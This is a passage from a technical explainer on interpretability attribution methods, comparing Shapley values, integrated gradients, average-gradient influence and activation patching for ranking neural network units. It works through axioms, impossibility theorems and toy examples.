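where the sum runs over all sets T that leave out unit i. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the units in T come before i. In the toy network, restoring h1 adds 1 if h2 is still at zero and nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so h1 scores 0.5, and so does h2. Restoring h3 always adds 0.3 and restoring h4 adds nothing.

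Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula satisfies completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity for functions of sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scores for input features, summarises the proof, which uses AND gates. Each AND gate outputs 1 only if all units in some set are present. The dummy axiom gives every unit outside the set a score of zero, and symmetry and completeness then divide the 1 equally among the units inside it. Any function of sets is a weighted sum of AND gates, so linearity determines its scores. The toy network's OR gate equals h1 + h2 − (h1 AND h2) when units are either present or absent, so h1 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

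Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree when the units have different activations. If h1 is 1 and h2 is 3, min(1, h1 + h2) reaches its cap a quarter of the way along the straight line from zero, so integrated gradients gives 0.25 to h1 and 0.75 to h2. The Shapley value gives 0.5 to each because either one alone reaches the cap. For min(h1, h2) at the same activations, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to h1, because h1 is the smaller activation all along the line, while the Shapley value again gives 0.5 to each. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the preference between these last two results "somewhat subjective".

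Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find integrated gradients more equitable than the Shapley value when activations are raised to different powers. For example, if two activations are each at a distance of 2 from the reference, multiplying the first distance to the power of 100 by the second distance gives 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value splits this equally, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to the first activation, in proportion to the powers.

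The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation, because it uses the output for every set of units. Sarpong and Commey consider an exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features.

### Friedman's theorem and its extra condition

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value belong to one family. Let γ(t) be any path from r to h. The corresponding path method credits each unit with its gradient times its movement along the way:

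Sᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂hᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt.

Integrated gradients uses the straight path. Restoring units one after another follows a path along the edges of a box, and the Shapley value is the average over all n! such paths. Friedman showed in a working paper that any additive cost-sharing method that satisfies the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, possibly of infinitely many. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) later gave a direct proof that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. Completeness is part of the cost-sharing problem because the shares must add up to the total cost.

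*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* extended this theorem to neural networks, but *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* showed that the extension fails without a further condition, because activations, unlike demands in cost sharing, can lower the output. In the counterexample, M = h1·h2, the reference is (0, 0), the actual activations are (1, 0), and the method gives the units scores of 1 and −1. A path from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 1), then (1, 0) produces these scores. Raising h2 while h1 is 0 has no effect, raising h1 while h2 is 1 adds 1, and lowering h2 again subtracts 1. The scores add up to zero, as they should, and the method meets the dummy axiom and linearity. But the −1 makes little sense, because h2 has the same value at both ends and nothing between the reference and the actual activations lowers the output.

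The missing condition is non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as activations move from their reference values towards their actual values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that the attribution functions satisfying completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and this condition are exactly the weighted averages of attributions along monotone paths, where no activation ever reverses direction. This result holds for analytic functions, which are smooth, and extends to networks with ReLUs as long as the score exists and the paths do not run along a kink. For example, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink of max(h1, h2), where the gradient does not exist, so integrated gradients has no value for that path. In the toy network, the path crosses the kink at a single point, which does not affect the score.

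### Arguments for the straight path

There are infinitely many monotone paths. The 2017 paper argued that only the straight one satisfies symmetry, but Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas later found others that do. These paths are straight whenever two units share the same activation and reference value, which is the only case the symmetry axiom covers, and curved otherwise.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by also requiring affine scale invariance, which means that scores stay the same when an activation is measured on a different scale. In their example, an input changes from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match. If every unit differs from its reference value, rescaling can make all reference values 0 and all actual values 1. All units then have equal values, so symmetry applies to every pair and the path must be straight. The Shapley value also meets both requirements,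 and the theorem excludes it only by assuming that the score comes from a single path.

Another theorem by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn needs no assumption about paths and replaces symmetry with proportionality. Proportionality means that if M depends only on the sum of the activations, then scores relative to a zero reference are proportional to the activations. For min(1, h1 + h2) with activations of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the proportional scores 0.25 and 0.75, but the Shapley value does not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network.

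Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends the use of integrated gradients inside networks, instead adds consistency under a change of coordinates. A layer's activations form a vector, which one can describe with any set of axes. Rotate the axes so that the first one points from r to h. Only the first coordinate now differs from its reference value, so it should receive everything:

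if h − r = (c, 0, …, 0) in the new axes, then S1 = M(h) − M(r) and all other scores are 0.

Restoring units in a fixed order breaks this requirement. Suppose M = h1², both activations are 1 and the reference is zero. Let u = (h1 + h2)/√2 be the coordinate along the activation vector and v = (h1 − h2)/√2 the coordinate at right angles to it. Restoring h1 first raises v from 0 to 0.71, and restoring h2 then brings it back to 0. The gradient along v is √2·h1, so the increase contributes 0.5 and the decrease contributes −1. The path method therefore assigns 1.5 to u and −0.5 to v, even though the layer has no activation along v. On the straight path, v stays at 0, so u gets the full 1.

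For M = h1², averaging over both orders would cancel the error, since raising h2 first gives v a score of +0.5. The proof therefore needs a function for which such errors cannot cancel, such as M = −½·u·v². Integrating by parts gives v a score of ∫ ½·v² du. This is positive on any monotone path unless v stays at zero, because u only increases. The same argument works for every direction at right angles to h − r. A weighted average of monotone paths therefore meets the requirement only if all its weight is on the straight path.

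The argument has two weak points. It starts from Friedman's theorem, so for neural networks it also requires non-decreasing positivity, which is not among the five requirements in the post. It also assumes that the path stays fixed when the axes rotate. A method that used a new monotone path after the rotation would pass automatically, because such a path cannot move a coordinate that starts and ends at the same value. The Shapley value, recomputed in the rotated axes, passes for the same reason.

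Apollo Research justifies the requirement by arguing that hidden layers have no obvious preferred axes. This is plausible for the running list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token, but less plausible for neurons, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes their axes special.

For this reason, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) used integrated gradients to measure how strongly directions in neighbouring layers affect each other. Its method for choosing directions isolated relevant features in two small networks, one trained on modular addition and one on image classification, but brought no substantial improvement on language models. The experiment tested the choice of directions and the scores together, so the language model result is not clear evidence against integrated gradients.

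### The average gradient

A different list of axioms leads to a different score. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define the internal influence of a unit as its average gradient over a set of inputs P, which the researcher chooses:

**Sᵢ = average over P of ∂M/∂hᵢ.**

P may contain a single image, all images of cats, or the points on the line between a reference input and an actual one.

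The derivation starts with the inputs of a network and three axioms. First, for a linear function M = α1·x1 + … + αn·xn, the score of each input is its coefficient αᵢ. Second, if two functions have the same gradient with respect to an input everywhere in P, that input gets the same score in both. Third, the score for a mixture of sets of inputs is the matching mixture of their separate scores. The proof replaces M at a single point with a linear function that has the same gradient there. By the second axiom, the scores stay the same, and by the first, each score equals the linear function's coefficient, which is the gradient. Averaging over P then gives the formula.

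Two more axioms extend the result to internal units. Cutting the network in two exposes a unit, and slice invariance requires the unit to get the same score under two cuts if it takes the same values and the output depends on it in the same way. Preprocessing requires that an internal unit always equal to one of the inputs get the same score as that input. To score a unit, Leino and colleagues cut the network so that the unit appears as an extra input next to the original ones. Preprocessing gives it the score of an input, the average gradient, and slice invariance extends this score to every other cut.

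Integrated gradients, applied to a layer's activations, does not satisfy slice invariance. Suppose a unit a passes unchanged through two layers, while its neighbour has the value c in the earlier layer and b = c² in the later one. The output is a·b, all three values are 1 and the reference is zero. In the later layer, the gradient for a is b, which equals t along the straight line from the reference (t = 0) to the actual values (t = 1), so a scores 0.5. In the earlier layer, the gradient for a is c², which equals t², so a scores 0.33. The scores differ because the straight line between the same endpoints passes through different combinations of values in the two layers. The average gradient over actual inputs is 1 in both layers.

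The two lists are incompatible even for a linear function, though both look reasonable. If M = 2·h1, with h1 = 3 and a zero reference, completeness and the dummy axiom require a score of 6, while Leino and colleagues' first axiom requires a score of 2. Each uniqueness theorem is therefore correct for its own list, and neither shows that the other score is wrong. The 6 is an amount of output, and the 2 is a rate, the output gained per unit of activation. Leino and colleagues call the amount "attribution" and the rate "influence", and suspect that they have complementary uses. The difference is close to that between what a unit did cause on a prompt and what it could cause.

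Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign, which they observed in a real classifier of positive and negative reviews. Their example is a network that computes h = −x and outputs h. For x = 1 the output is −1, compared with 0 at the reference. Since h is the only unit in its layer, it should get a score of −1, but its internal influence is +1. The +1 is correct as a rate, because raising h would raise the output. It is misleading only if read as h's contribution, which is negative because h is negative.

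Their ablations on 100 photographs show the drawback of this when the aim is to find the units behind a prediction. Internal influence scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the fall in the classifier's top score, compared with 0.79 for conductance, a version of integrated gradients for hidden units. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the predicted label for only 5 of the 100 images. With conductance, removing an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change the label. An ablation measures an amount, so this comparison favours scores that also measure amounts.

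### The dispute over completeness

Leino and colleagues reject completeness for influence and doubt that even attribution requires it. Game theorists use two indices of voting power, only one of which satisfies completeness. Leino and colleagues cite Philip Straffin's analysis, in which the choice between the indices depends on how independently the voters act. A commenter on the Apollo Research post would also drop completeness, doubting that any sensible score can satisfy it, and sees no reason to care about gradients near the reference. Someone replying on behalf of the post tentatively argues that completeness keeps scores properly normalised and that scores without any bound hardly seem to be attributions, and invites counterarguments.

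Normalisation can change the ranking when units are redundant. Let y = min(1, h1 + h2 + h3) + 0.3·h4, with all activations at 1 and a zero reference. Any one of the first three units is enough to reach the cap. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both give 0.33 to each of them and 0.3 to h4. The Banzhaf value, which the survey by Sarpong and Commey describes as an alternative to Shapley's, gives every set of other units equal weight. Restoring h1 raises y only if h2 and h3 are both absent, which is true of a quarter of the sets, so h1, h2 and h3 score 0.25 each. The scores then add up to 1.05 instead of 1.3, and h4 ranks first instead of last. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom, so the two rankings differ only because of completeness.

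A researcher can rescale almost any set of scores to satisfy completeness without changing the order of the units. For example, multiplying the toy network's first-order estimates by 4.33 gives (0, 0, 1.3, 0), which satisfies completeness but still leaves h1 and h2 at zero. Completeness constrains the order only when combined with other requirements, especially linearity, which this rescaling breaks.

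A common scale matters more when a researcher combines prompts. Suppose unit a scores 0.4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and unit b scores 0.2 and 0.5. Unit b has the higher total, 0.7 against 0.5. If a faulty method triples all scores on the first prompt, the order within each prompt stays the same, but unit a now has the higher total, 1.3 against 1.1. Completeness rules this out because it requires the scores on each prompt to add up to the change in output on that prompt.

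### Requirements for a ranking

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends completeness mainly for cases where the network's output matters as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not only for choosing the top label. Selecting activations is a different use, because only the order of the scores determines which units a researcher examines. The toy network shows which failures affect that order. The last row of the table shows the results of averaging the gradient over the straight line from the reference.

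| Scoring function | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 12.6 |
| First-order estimate | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| First-order estimate, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Removal in a fixed order | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Average gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

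The dummy axiom probably matters most. When a layer has thousands of units and few of them affect the output, a score that violates this axiom can fill the top of the ranking with irrelevant units, as ranking by activation size does with h4. Symmetry matters for a similar reason, because removing units in a fixed order ranks h2 first and ties h1 with a unit that does nothing.

A failure of implementation invariance does not always change the ranking. DeepLIFT gave the two equivalent networks scores of (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), which rank the inputs in the same order. Linearity matters when scores are added or subtracted before ranking. It is not needed after that, because squaring a list of positive scores breaks linearity without changing their order.

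Scale invariance matters whenever units have different natural scales. The average gradient lacks it, as any plain gradient does, whereas integrated gradients expresses every score in units of the output measure. A ranking needs this kind of common scale even on a single prompt, and completeness does not provide it. The rescaled first-order estimate is also scale-invariant, but like the average gradient, it ranks h3 at least as high as h1 and h2.

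A further requirement, symmetric monotonicity, constrains the order of the scores directly. For a single output measure, if one unit's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between the reference and the actual activations, its score divided by its change in activation must be at least as large too. For min(1, h1 + h2) with a reference of 0 and activations of 1 and 3, the gradients are always equal, so these ratios must be equal. Integrated gradients gives 0.25 for both units, but the Shapley value gives 0.5 for h1 and 0.17 for h2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients is the only score for smooth functions that satisfies symmetric monotonicity, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom.

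Experiments confirm that a score can fail completeness and still rank units usefully. Leino and colleagues ranked the 4,096 neurons in one layer of an image classifier by internal influence, kept those with the largest positive and negative values, and set the rest to zero. For the class "chainsaw", the share of images the network recognised rose from 14% to 71%. Choosing neurons by activation size raised it to only 21%. Influence also did better than activation size on the four other classes compared. The researchers used the recognition rate itself to choose how many neurons to keep, so the gains over the original network may be somewhat overstated.

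Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores by training small classifiers on each score's highest-ranked filters. Over four tasks with five labels each, accuracy with the top five filters was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation size. With 20 filters, conductance was only slightly ahead of gradient times activation, at 88% to 84%. Only conductance satisfies completeness, but the scores differ in several other ways, so the result does not show how much completeness itself helps.

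Apollo Research then gives up completeness when it combines scores across prompts. It squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root, so that positive and negative scores do not cancel. The combined scores no longer add up to any change in output, but a unit that scores zero on every prompt still gets a combined score of zero.

Even a score that meets all the requirements ranks units by their shares of the output, which may not be what the researcher needs. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms fail to produce a good selection of features. The toy network is another counterexample, because keeping only its two highest-scoring units, h1 and h2, retains 1.0 of the output, while keeping only h1 and h3 retains all 1.3.

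## What meeting the requirements does not guarantee

A score that satisfies completeness and linearity divides up the output consistently, but it may not show what happens when someone changes a unit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that for many questions about the effects of such changes, a complete and linear score can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value. Completeness and linearity are still compatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both.

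### Inferring behaviour from a score

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that understanding a model is not a well-defined aim without a concrete task, such as finding out how an applicant's income affects the predicted probability of a loan default, or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. For a unit inside a network, a comparable task is finding out whether raising its activation slightly would raise or lower the output.

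Suppose a unit has an activation of a = 1 and a reference value of 0, and consider two possible functions for the rest of the network:

M₁ = a and M₂ = 3a − 4·ReLU(a − 0.5).

Both functions are 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual activation. Each has only one unit, so completeness alone fixes that unit's score at 1. But M₂ rises to 1.5 at a = 0.5 and then falls, so increasing a from 1 to 1.1 lowers M₂ by 0.1, while it raises M₁ by 0.1. For other functions with one ReLU, the score fails to reflect local behaviour in other ways.

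| Output measure | Complete score | Change in output when a rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | +0.1 |
| 3a − 4·ReLU(a − 0.5) | 1 | −0.1 |
| 2a − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| 2a − 4·ReLU(a − 0.5) | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that the output can be sensitive to a unit that scores zero. The example also works in a layer with many units. If the other units contribute a separate term that is the same in every row, linearity lets us score the two terms separately. By the dummy axiom, each unit scores zero for the term it does not appear in, so each unit's score is still the same across the first three rows.

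Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test, in which the user sees the scores and chooses between two hypotheses, such as "raising a raises the output" and "raising a lowers it". Suppose the user sees a score of 1 and chooses the first hypothesis with probability p. The user is then right with probability p if the function is M₁ and 1 − p if it is M₂. These two probabilities add up to 1, whatever rule the user follows. A perfect test would give a total of 2, while ignoring the score and tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p would also give 1.

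This result concerns the worst case. Without knowing more about the function, a user cannot guarantee better results than guessing, but a typical trained network need not resemble M₂. Bilodeau and colleagues also report experiments in which the limitation appeared in neural networks trained on real data.

The theorem requires a rich enough class of functions. The function must be free to behave one way near the actual activation and compensate elsewhere on the way to the reference. A linear function cannot do this, because its slope is the score divided by the distance from the reference. A limit on curvature also helps. If the gradient of a one-unit function can change by at most K per unit of activation, Taylor's theorem gives

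|gradient × (a − r) − score| ≤ ½·K·(a − r)².

With a distance of 1, a score of 1 and K = 0.5, the gradient must lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so it is positive. A ReLU network has no such limit because its gradient jumps at every kink.

The gradient at a = 1 gives the right answer in all five rows of the table, although it violates completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can succeed at local questions where complete and linear scores fail. The gradient is less reliable for large changes.

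### When the inputs are activations

Bilodeau and colleagues wrote about a model's inputs, but their argument requires only a function, a point and a reference. It therefore also applies to a layer's activations, with the rest of the network as the function, provided that function is rich enough. If only a linear map lies between the units and the output measure, the researcher can calculate each slope from the score and the distance from the reference. Earlier layers usually have many non-linear steps after them, and the example above requires only one ReLU.

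How much this matters depends on the intervention. Steering adds to an activation, so the researcher needs to know how the output changes near the activation's actual value and beyond it. M₁ and M₂ show that a score that satisfies completeness may not indicate whether steering will raise or lower the output.

Ablation is different because it moves the unit all the way to the reference. Setting a to zero lowers both M₁ and M₂ by exactly 1, which matches the score. The score also matches the effect of ablation for any additive function, which is a sum of terms that each depend on one unit. Bilodeau and colleagues built their counterexamples from additive functions, so those examples do not show that complete scores fail to predict ablations. However, the ablation must use the same reference value as the score. Replacing a with an average of 0.5 instead of zero would raise M₂ from 1 to 1.5.

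Interactions between units produce counterexamples for ablation too. Let h1 and h2 both be 1, with a reference of zero. In each function below, the two units are interchangeable, and removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Completeness and symmetry therefore give each unit a score of 0.5.

| Output measure | Score of h1 | Change after removing h1 alone | Change after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
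| 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5·(h1 + h2) − 2·ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | 0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

In the last row, removing h1 raises the output even though its score is positive. Completeness guarantees only the effect of removing all the units in the layer together. The effect of removing one unit depends on how it interacts with the others.

Such reversals may be uncommon in practice, since the gradient usually had the right sign when Guo and colleagues ablated single latents. But that is evidence about the plain gradient, not about complete scores.

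The theorem also limits only what can be learned from a score alone. A researcher with access to the network can change the activation and observe the result.

### Repeated evaluation

Once a researcher has defined the task, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of repeatedly evaluating the model under the changes in question. They prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients.

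Suppose a researcher wants to know whether raising an activation by up to 0.5 ever lowers the output. They can draw amounts between 0 and 0.5 at random and rerun the rest of the network with each one. If a fraction q of the possible amounts lowers the output, n runs miss all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1, 29 runs bring this probability below 5%. The number of runs needed does not depend on the network's size or the function's shape. But even if no run lowers the output, a narrow range of amounts may still lower it, because q could be much smaller than 0.1.

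Like ablation, this method is fast enough for a short list of units but too slow for every unit in a large layer. Attribution scores are therefore still useful for choosing which units to test, even when they are not reliable enough to replace the test.

### Correlated features and retrained models

Another impossibility result concerns rankings that are supposed to hold for more than one model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider models that differ only in the random choices made during training. They ask for a single ranking of the input features with three properties:

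- It is faithful if it puts feature a above feature b whenever a has the higher score in the model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, so it allows no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, which is about the sum of the scores.

The theorem assumes that the class of models has the Rashomon property, named after a film whose witnesses contradict each other. For two correlated features a and b, this means that there is a model f in which a scores higher and a model f′ in which b scores higher. The contradiction follows in four steps:

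1. A complete ranking puts either a above b or b above a. Suppose it puts a above b.
2. A stable ranking keeps that order for f′.
3. A faithful ranking must put b above a for f′, because b has the higher score there.
4. The ranking cannot do both. If it had put b above a in the first step, the same conflict would arise with f.

Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically. The core proof assumes only the Rashomon property, so its relevance in practice depends on whether that property holds.

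When two features are strongly correlated, models that rank them in opposite orders can have almost the same error as a model that weights them correctly. Suppose the quantity to predict is 1.5a + 1.5b, where a and b each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The models 2a + b and a + 2b rank the features in opposite orders. Each makes an error of 0.5 times the difference between a and b, so the mean squared error is 0.5 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. This error falls from 0.5 at ρ = 0 to 0.01 at ρ = 0.98, where training only weakly favors the exact model, 1.5a + 1.5b, over the other two. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that if two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model swaps their scores and leaves the model's expected loss unchanged.

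They also measured how often rankings change between models by training 50 models made of decision trees on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and scoring the features with SHAP. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of the comparisons between models. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance changed places in only 2%. Instability therefore requires both high correlation and similar importance. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, but part of this came from using different test data for each model, and the share was 23% with a fixed test set.

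Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting ties between features that remain indistinguishable. This makes the ranking more stable, but it is no longer complete. Averaging was slow to stabilise the order of the two measurements of tumour size, which still swapped places 30% of the time when each ranking averaged 25 models. The reported rate of zero for averages of 50 is weak evidence, because only 50 models were available and every average probably included all of them.

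### One network and many

The Attribution Impossibility does not apply to a ranking of activations in one fixed network. With only one model, every ranking is stable by definition. Sorting the units by score gives a faithful ranking, and breaking ties by an arbitrary rule makes it complete. Caraker and colleagues note that a fixed training procedure with a fixed random seed gives the same ranking every time, and that the conflict among these properties appears only when someone retrains the model or compares several models.

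The theorem is also hard to state for the neurons of retrained networks. Input features such as income stay the same from one model to the next, but the 17th neuron of a layer has no fixed counterpart after retraining. A researcher would first have to match the neurons of the two networks, and some might have no match.

*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, measured a related instability in scores for parts of the input. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The study connects this to implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores. The requirement doesn't apply to networks that perform equally well but compute different functions, so scores can meet it and still change after retraining.

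Caraker and colleagues offer only suggestive evidence about language models. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five random seeds and ranked tokens by the attention they received. About 14.5% of neighbouring pairs of tokens changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. However, attention weights are not attribution scores, and the experiment ranked tokens rather than internal units.

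The argument might extend to sparse autoencoders, which researchers can retrain while the language model stays fixed. Suppose two autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activations equally well and both contain recognisable versions of the same two latents, but the latent that scores higher in one scores lower in the other. Then no single ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to both autoencoders. This is an inference, since Caraker and colleagues prove nothing about autoencoders. It requires a reliable way to match latents between training runs, and researchers would have to measure how often their order reverses.

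### Testing a score on the decision it serves

Different attribution methods often rank the same features differently. In a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey, who cite this comparison, argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, and that studies should report the assumptions behind their scores.

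A score can describe the network correctly and still mislead a researcher about what a unit represents. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity a model predicts but help the model by cancelling noise. Suppose one unit carries a signal plus noise, 1 + 0.4, and another carries only the noise, 0.4. The network subtracts the second from the first and outputs 1. With a zero reference, integrated gradients gives the units scores of 1.4 and −0.4. The −0.4 correctly describes the second unit's effect on the output, which would rise to 1.4 if the unit were removed. But the score would mislead a researcher looking for units that represent the signal, because the second unit contains no information about it.

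A researcher should therefore start with the decision that the ranking will inform. Guo and colleagues make the same point about interventions, arguing that one must specify the change to the activations before defining the effect that a score should estimate. For example, "Which latents matter for this answer?" is too vague to test. A testable version is "Which five latents should we steer, at this strength, to make this wrong answer less likely?", which specifies the units, the change and the output measure.

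The researcher can then test the score on that decision. For the steering example, they could take the 50 highest-ranked latents and 50 others chosen at random, steer each one at the intended strength on 50 prompts not used for the ranking, and record the change in the log-probability of the wrong answer. At a hundred runs a second, these 5,000 runs and one unsteered run per prompt for comparison take less than a minute. If the latents with the highest scores do not have the largest effects, the score is unsuitable for this decision, whichever axioms it satisfies. The 50 random latents are essential because testing only the highest-ranked latents cannot reveal that latents with low scores have effects just as large.

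## Computing the scores

Researchers use six main procedures to score units, which differ in how often they run the network and how they treat its non-linear steps. A small example can illustrate all six. An input x feeds two units, h1 = x and h2 = x², and the output measure is y = h1·h2. The input is 0 at the reference and 1 on the prompt of interest, so both activations and y go from 0 to 1. Swapping the two units' values would not change y.

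### Exact patching

Exact patching is the ablation or activation patching that the cheaper scores try to approximate, with a separate run for each unit. The score is

Sᵢ = M(h) − M(h with hᵢ set to rᵢ).

For n units, exact patching takes n + 2 forward passes, one for each unit and one unchanged run on each of the two prompts, and no backward pass. In the example, both units score 1. Their total of 2 violates completeness, as with the AND gate, but exact patching satisfies the other four requirements.

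The Shapley value also accounts for combinations of units, but calculating it exactly requires a run of the model for every possible set of units. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) instead used sampling to estimate the Shapley values of filters in the image classifier Inception-v3. Their multi-armed bandit algorithm, which uses most of its runs on units whose rank is still uncertain, found the top units orders of magnitude faster than earlier sampling methods. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters effectively destroyed the classifier's accuracy. Sampling still takes many forward passes, and none of the language model comparisons below includes this method.

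### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all the separate runs with the first-order estimate, using reference values r from a second prompt:

Sᵢ = (hᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂M/∂hᵢ.

To rank units for a task, one averages these scores over many pairs of prompts. Each pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Using a zero reference removes the need for one of the forward passes.

In the example, the gradient for each unit is the other unit's activation, so both score 1. These scores match exact patching because y is linear in each unit when the other is fixed. Attribution patching meets and fails the same requirements as exact patching, but it adds an error wherever the output is nonlinear. It misses saturated units and can overestimate the effect of a unit that has only just crossed a threshold. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − 1), the activation a is 1.1 and the reference is 0.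 The output has risen by only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1. Corrections exist for the worst errors, but they require extra passes.

The same passes also give scores for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. An edge's score is the change in the earlier component's output times the gradient at the later component's input.

### Integrated gradients inside a network

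The original integrated gradients method moves a network's inputs along a straight line, which usually moves the activations of a hidden layer along a curve. In the example, h1 rises steadily with x, while h2 = x² rises slowly at first and then faster. Three methods extend integrated gradients to hidden units, and each treats this curve differently.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, follows the curve. If t is the fraction of the way that the inputs have moved, a unit's conductance is

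Sᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂hᵢ × dhᵢ/dt dt.

Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote the formula as a sum over all input variables, which was so slow to compute that they limited their ablation test to 100 images. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) used the chain rule to remove that sum. Their version runs the network at Z evenly spaced points between the reference input and the actual one. At each point, it multiplies a unit's gradient by the change in the unit's activation since the previous point. It then adds up the products from all the points. This takes Z forward and Z backward passes, plus one forward pass for the reference.

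In the example, the exact integrals give h1 a score of ∫x² dx = 0.33 and h2 a score of ∫x·2x dx = 0.67. Sums with ten steps give 0.385 and 0.715, a total that is 10% too high, and with 100 steps the total is still 1% too high. Conductance also gives the right answer for the network that doubles its input and caps the result at 1. The hidden unit goes from 0 to 2 and has a gradient of 1 until it reaches the cap, so it scores 1, whereas attribution patching gives it 0.

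Integrated gradients over inputs, or IG-inputs, uses the same runs but a cruder sum. It averages the gradient over the Z points and multiplies by the unit's total change:

Sᵢ = (hᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂M/∂hᵢ over the points.

This gives 0.33 for h1, as before, but 0.5 for h2. Conductance gives more weight to the later gradients of h2, because h2 changes fastest there, while IG-inputs weights all points equally. Arora and colleagues call the IG-inputs path integral misspecified and consider it a reasonable approximation only if activations change at a roughly constant rate.

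Integrated gradients over activations, or IG-activations, moves all of a layer's activations from r to h along a straight line instead of a curve. This is the version already applied to the toy network, where both units score 0.5. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) counts Z passes for each layer, because every layer needs its own line. Five steps in a model with 32 layers take 160 forward and 160 backward passes. A layer's units have to move together to keep the number of passes this low. If only one unit moved while the others kept their actual values, the integral would equal that unit's exact patching effect, and the method would again need separate runs for every unit.

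### How the internal versions lose the original properties

The theorems about integrated gradients apply when a function's own inputs move along a straight line. None of the three versions for internal activations fully meets those conditions.

Conductance keeps completeness because it is a path method, but its path need not be straight. h1 and h2 are interchangeable to the rest of the network and have equal activations and reference values, yet conductance gives one of them twice the score of the other. The path can even turn back on itself. If h2 is 4x(1 − x) instead of x², its activation rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. For y = h1·h2, conductance is 0.67 for h1 and −0.67 for h2, even though patching either unit alone doesn't change the output and h2 has the same activation on both inputs. Non-decreasing positivity rules out this kind of score.

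IG-inputs gives h2 a score of zero in that case, because h2's total change is zero. But IG-inputs breaks completeness, since its scores in the original example add up to 0.83 instead of 1. It also breaks symmetry, with scores of 0.33 and 0.5.

IG-activations satisfies all five requirements within the layer whose activations it varies. But the points along its path are mixed activations that perhaps no real prompt would produce, and a unit that passes unchanged through two layers can get a different score in each.

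The layer structure of a language model limits completeness for all of these methods. The scores of one layer's neurons may not add up to the full change in the output, because the running list of numbers (the residual stream) also carries information past them. For example, if y = x + h and h = x, then y rises by 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the neuron h scores only 1 because the other 1 comes directly from x. Scores from different layers can also count the same effect twice. If one unit passes its value to a unit in the next layer, both get the full score for its effect. A list that mixes layers is still useful for finding important units, but the sum of its scores has no meaning.

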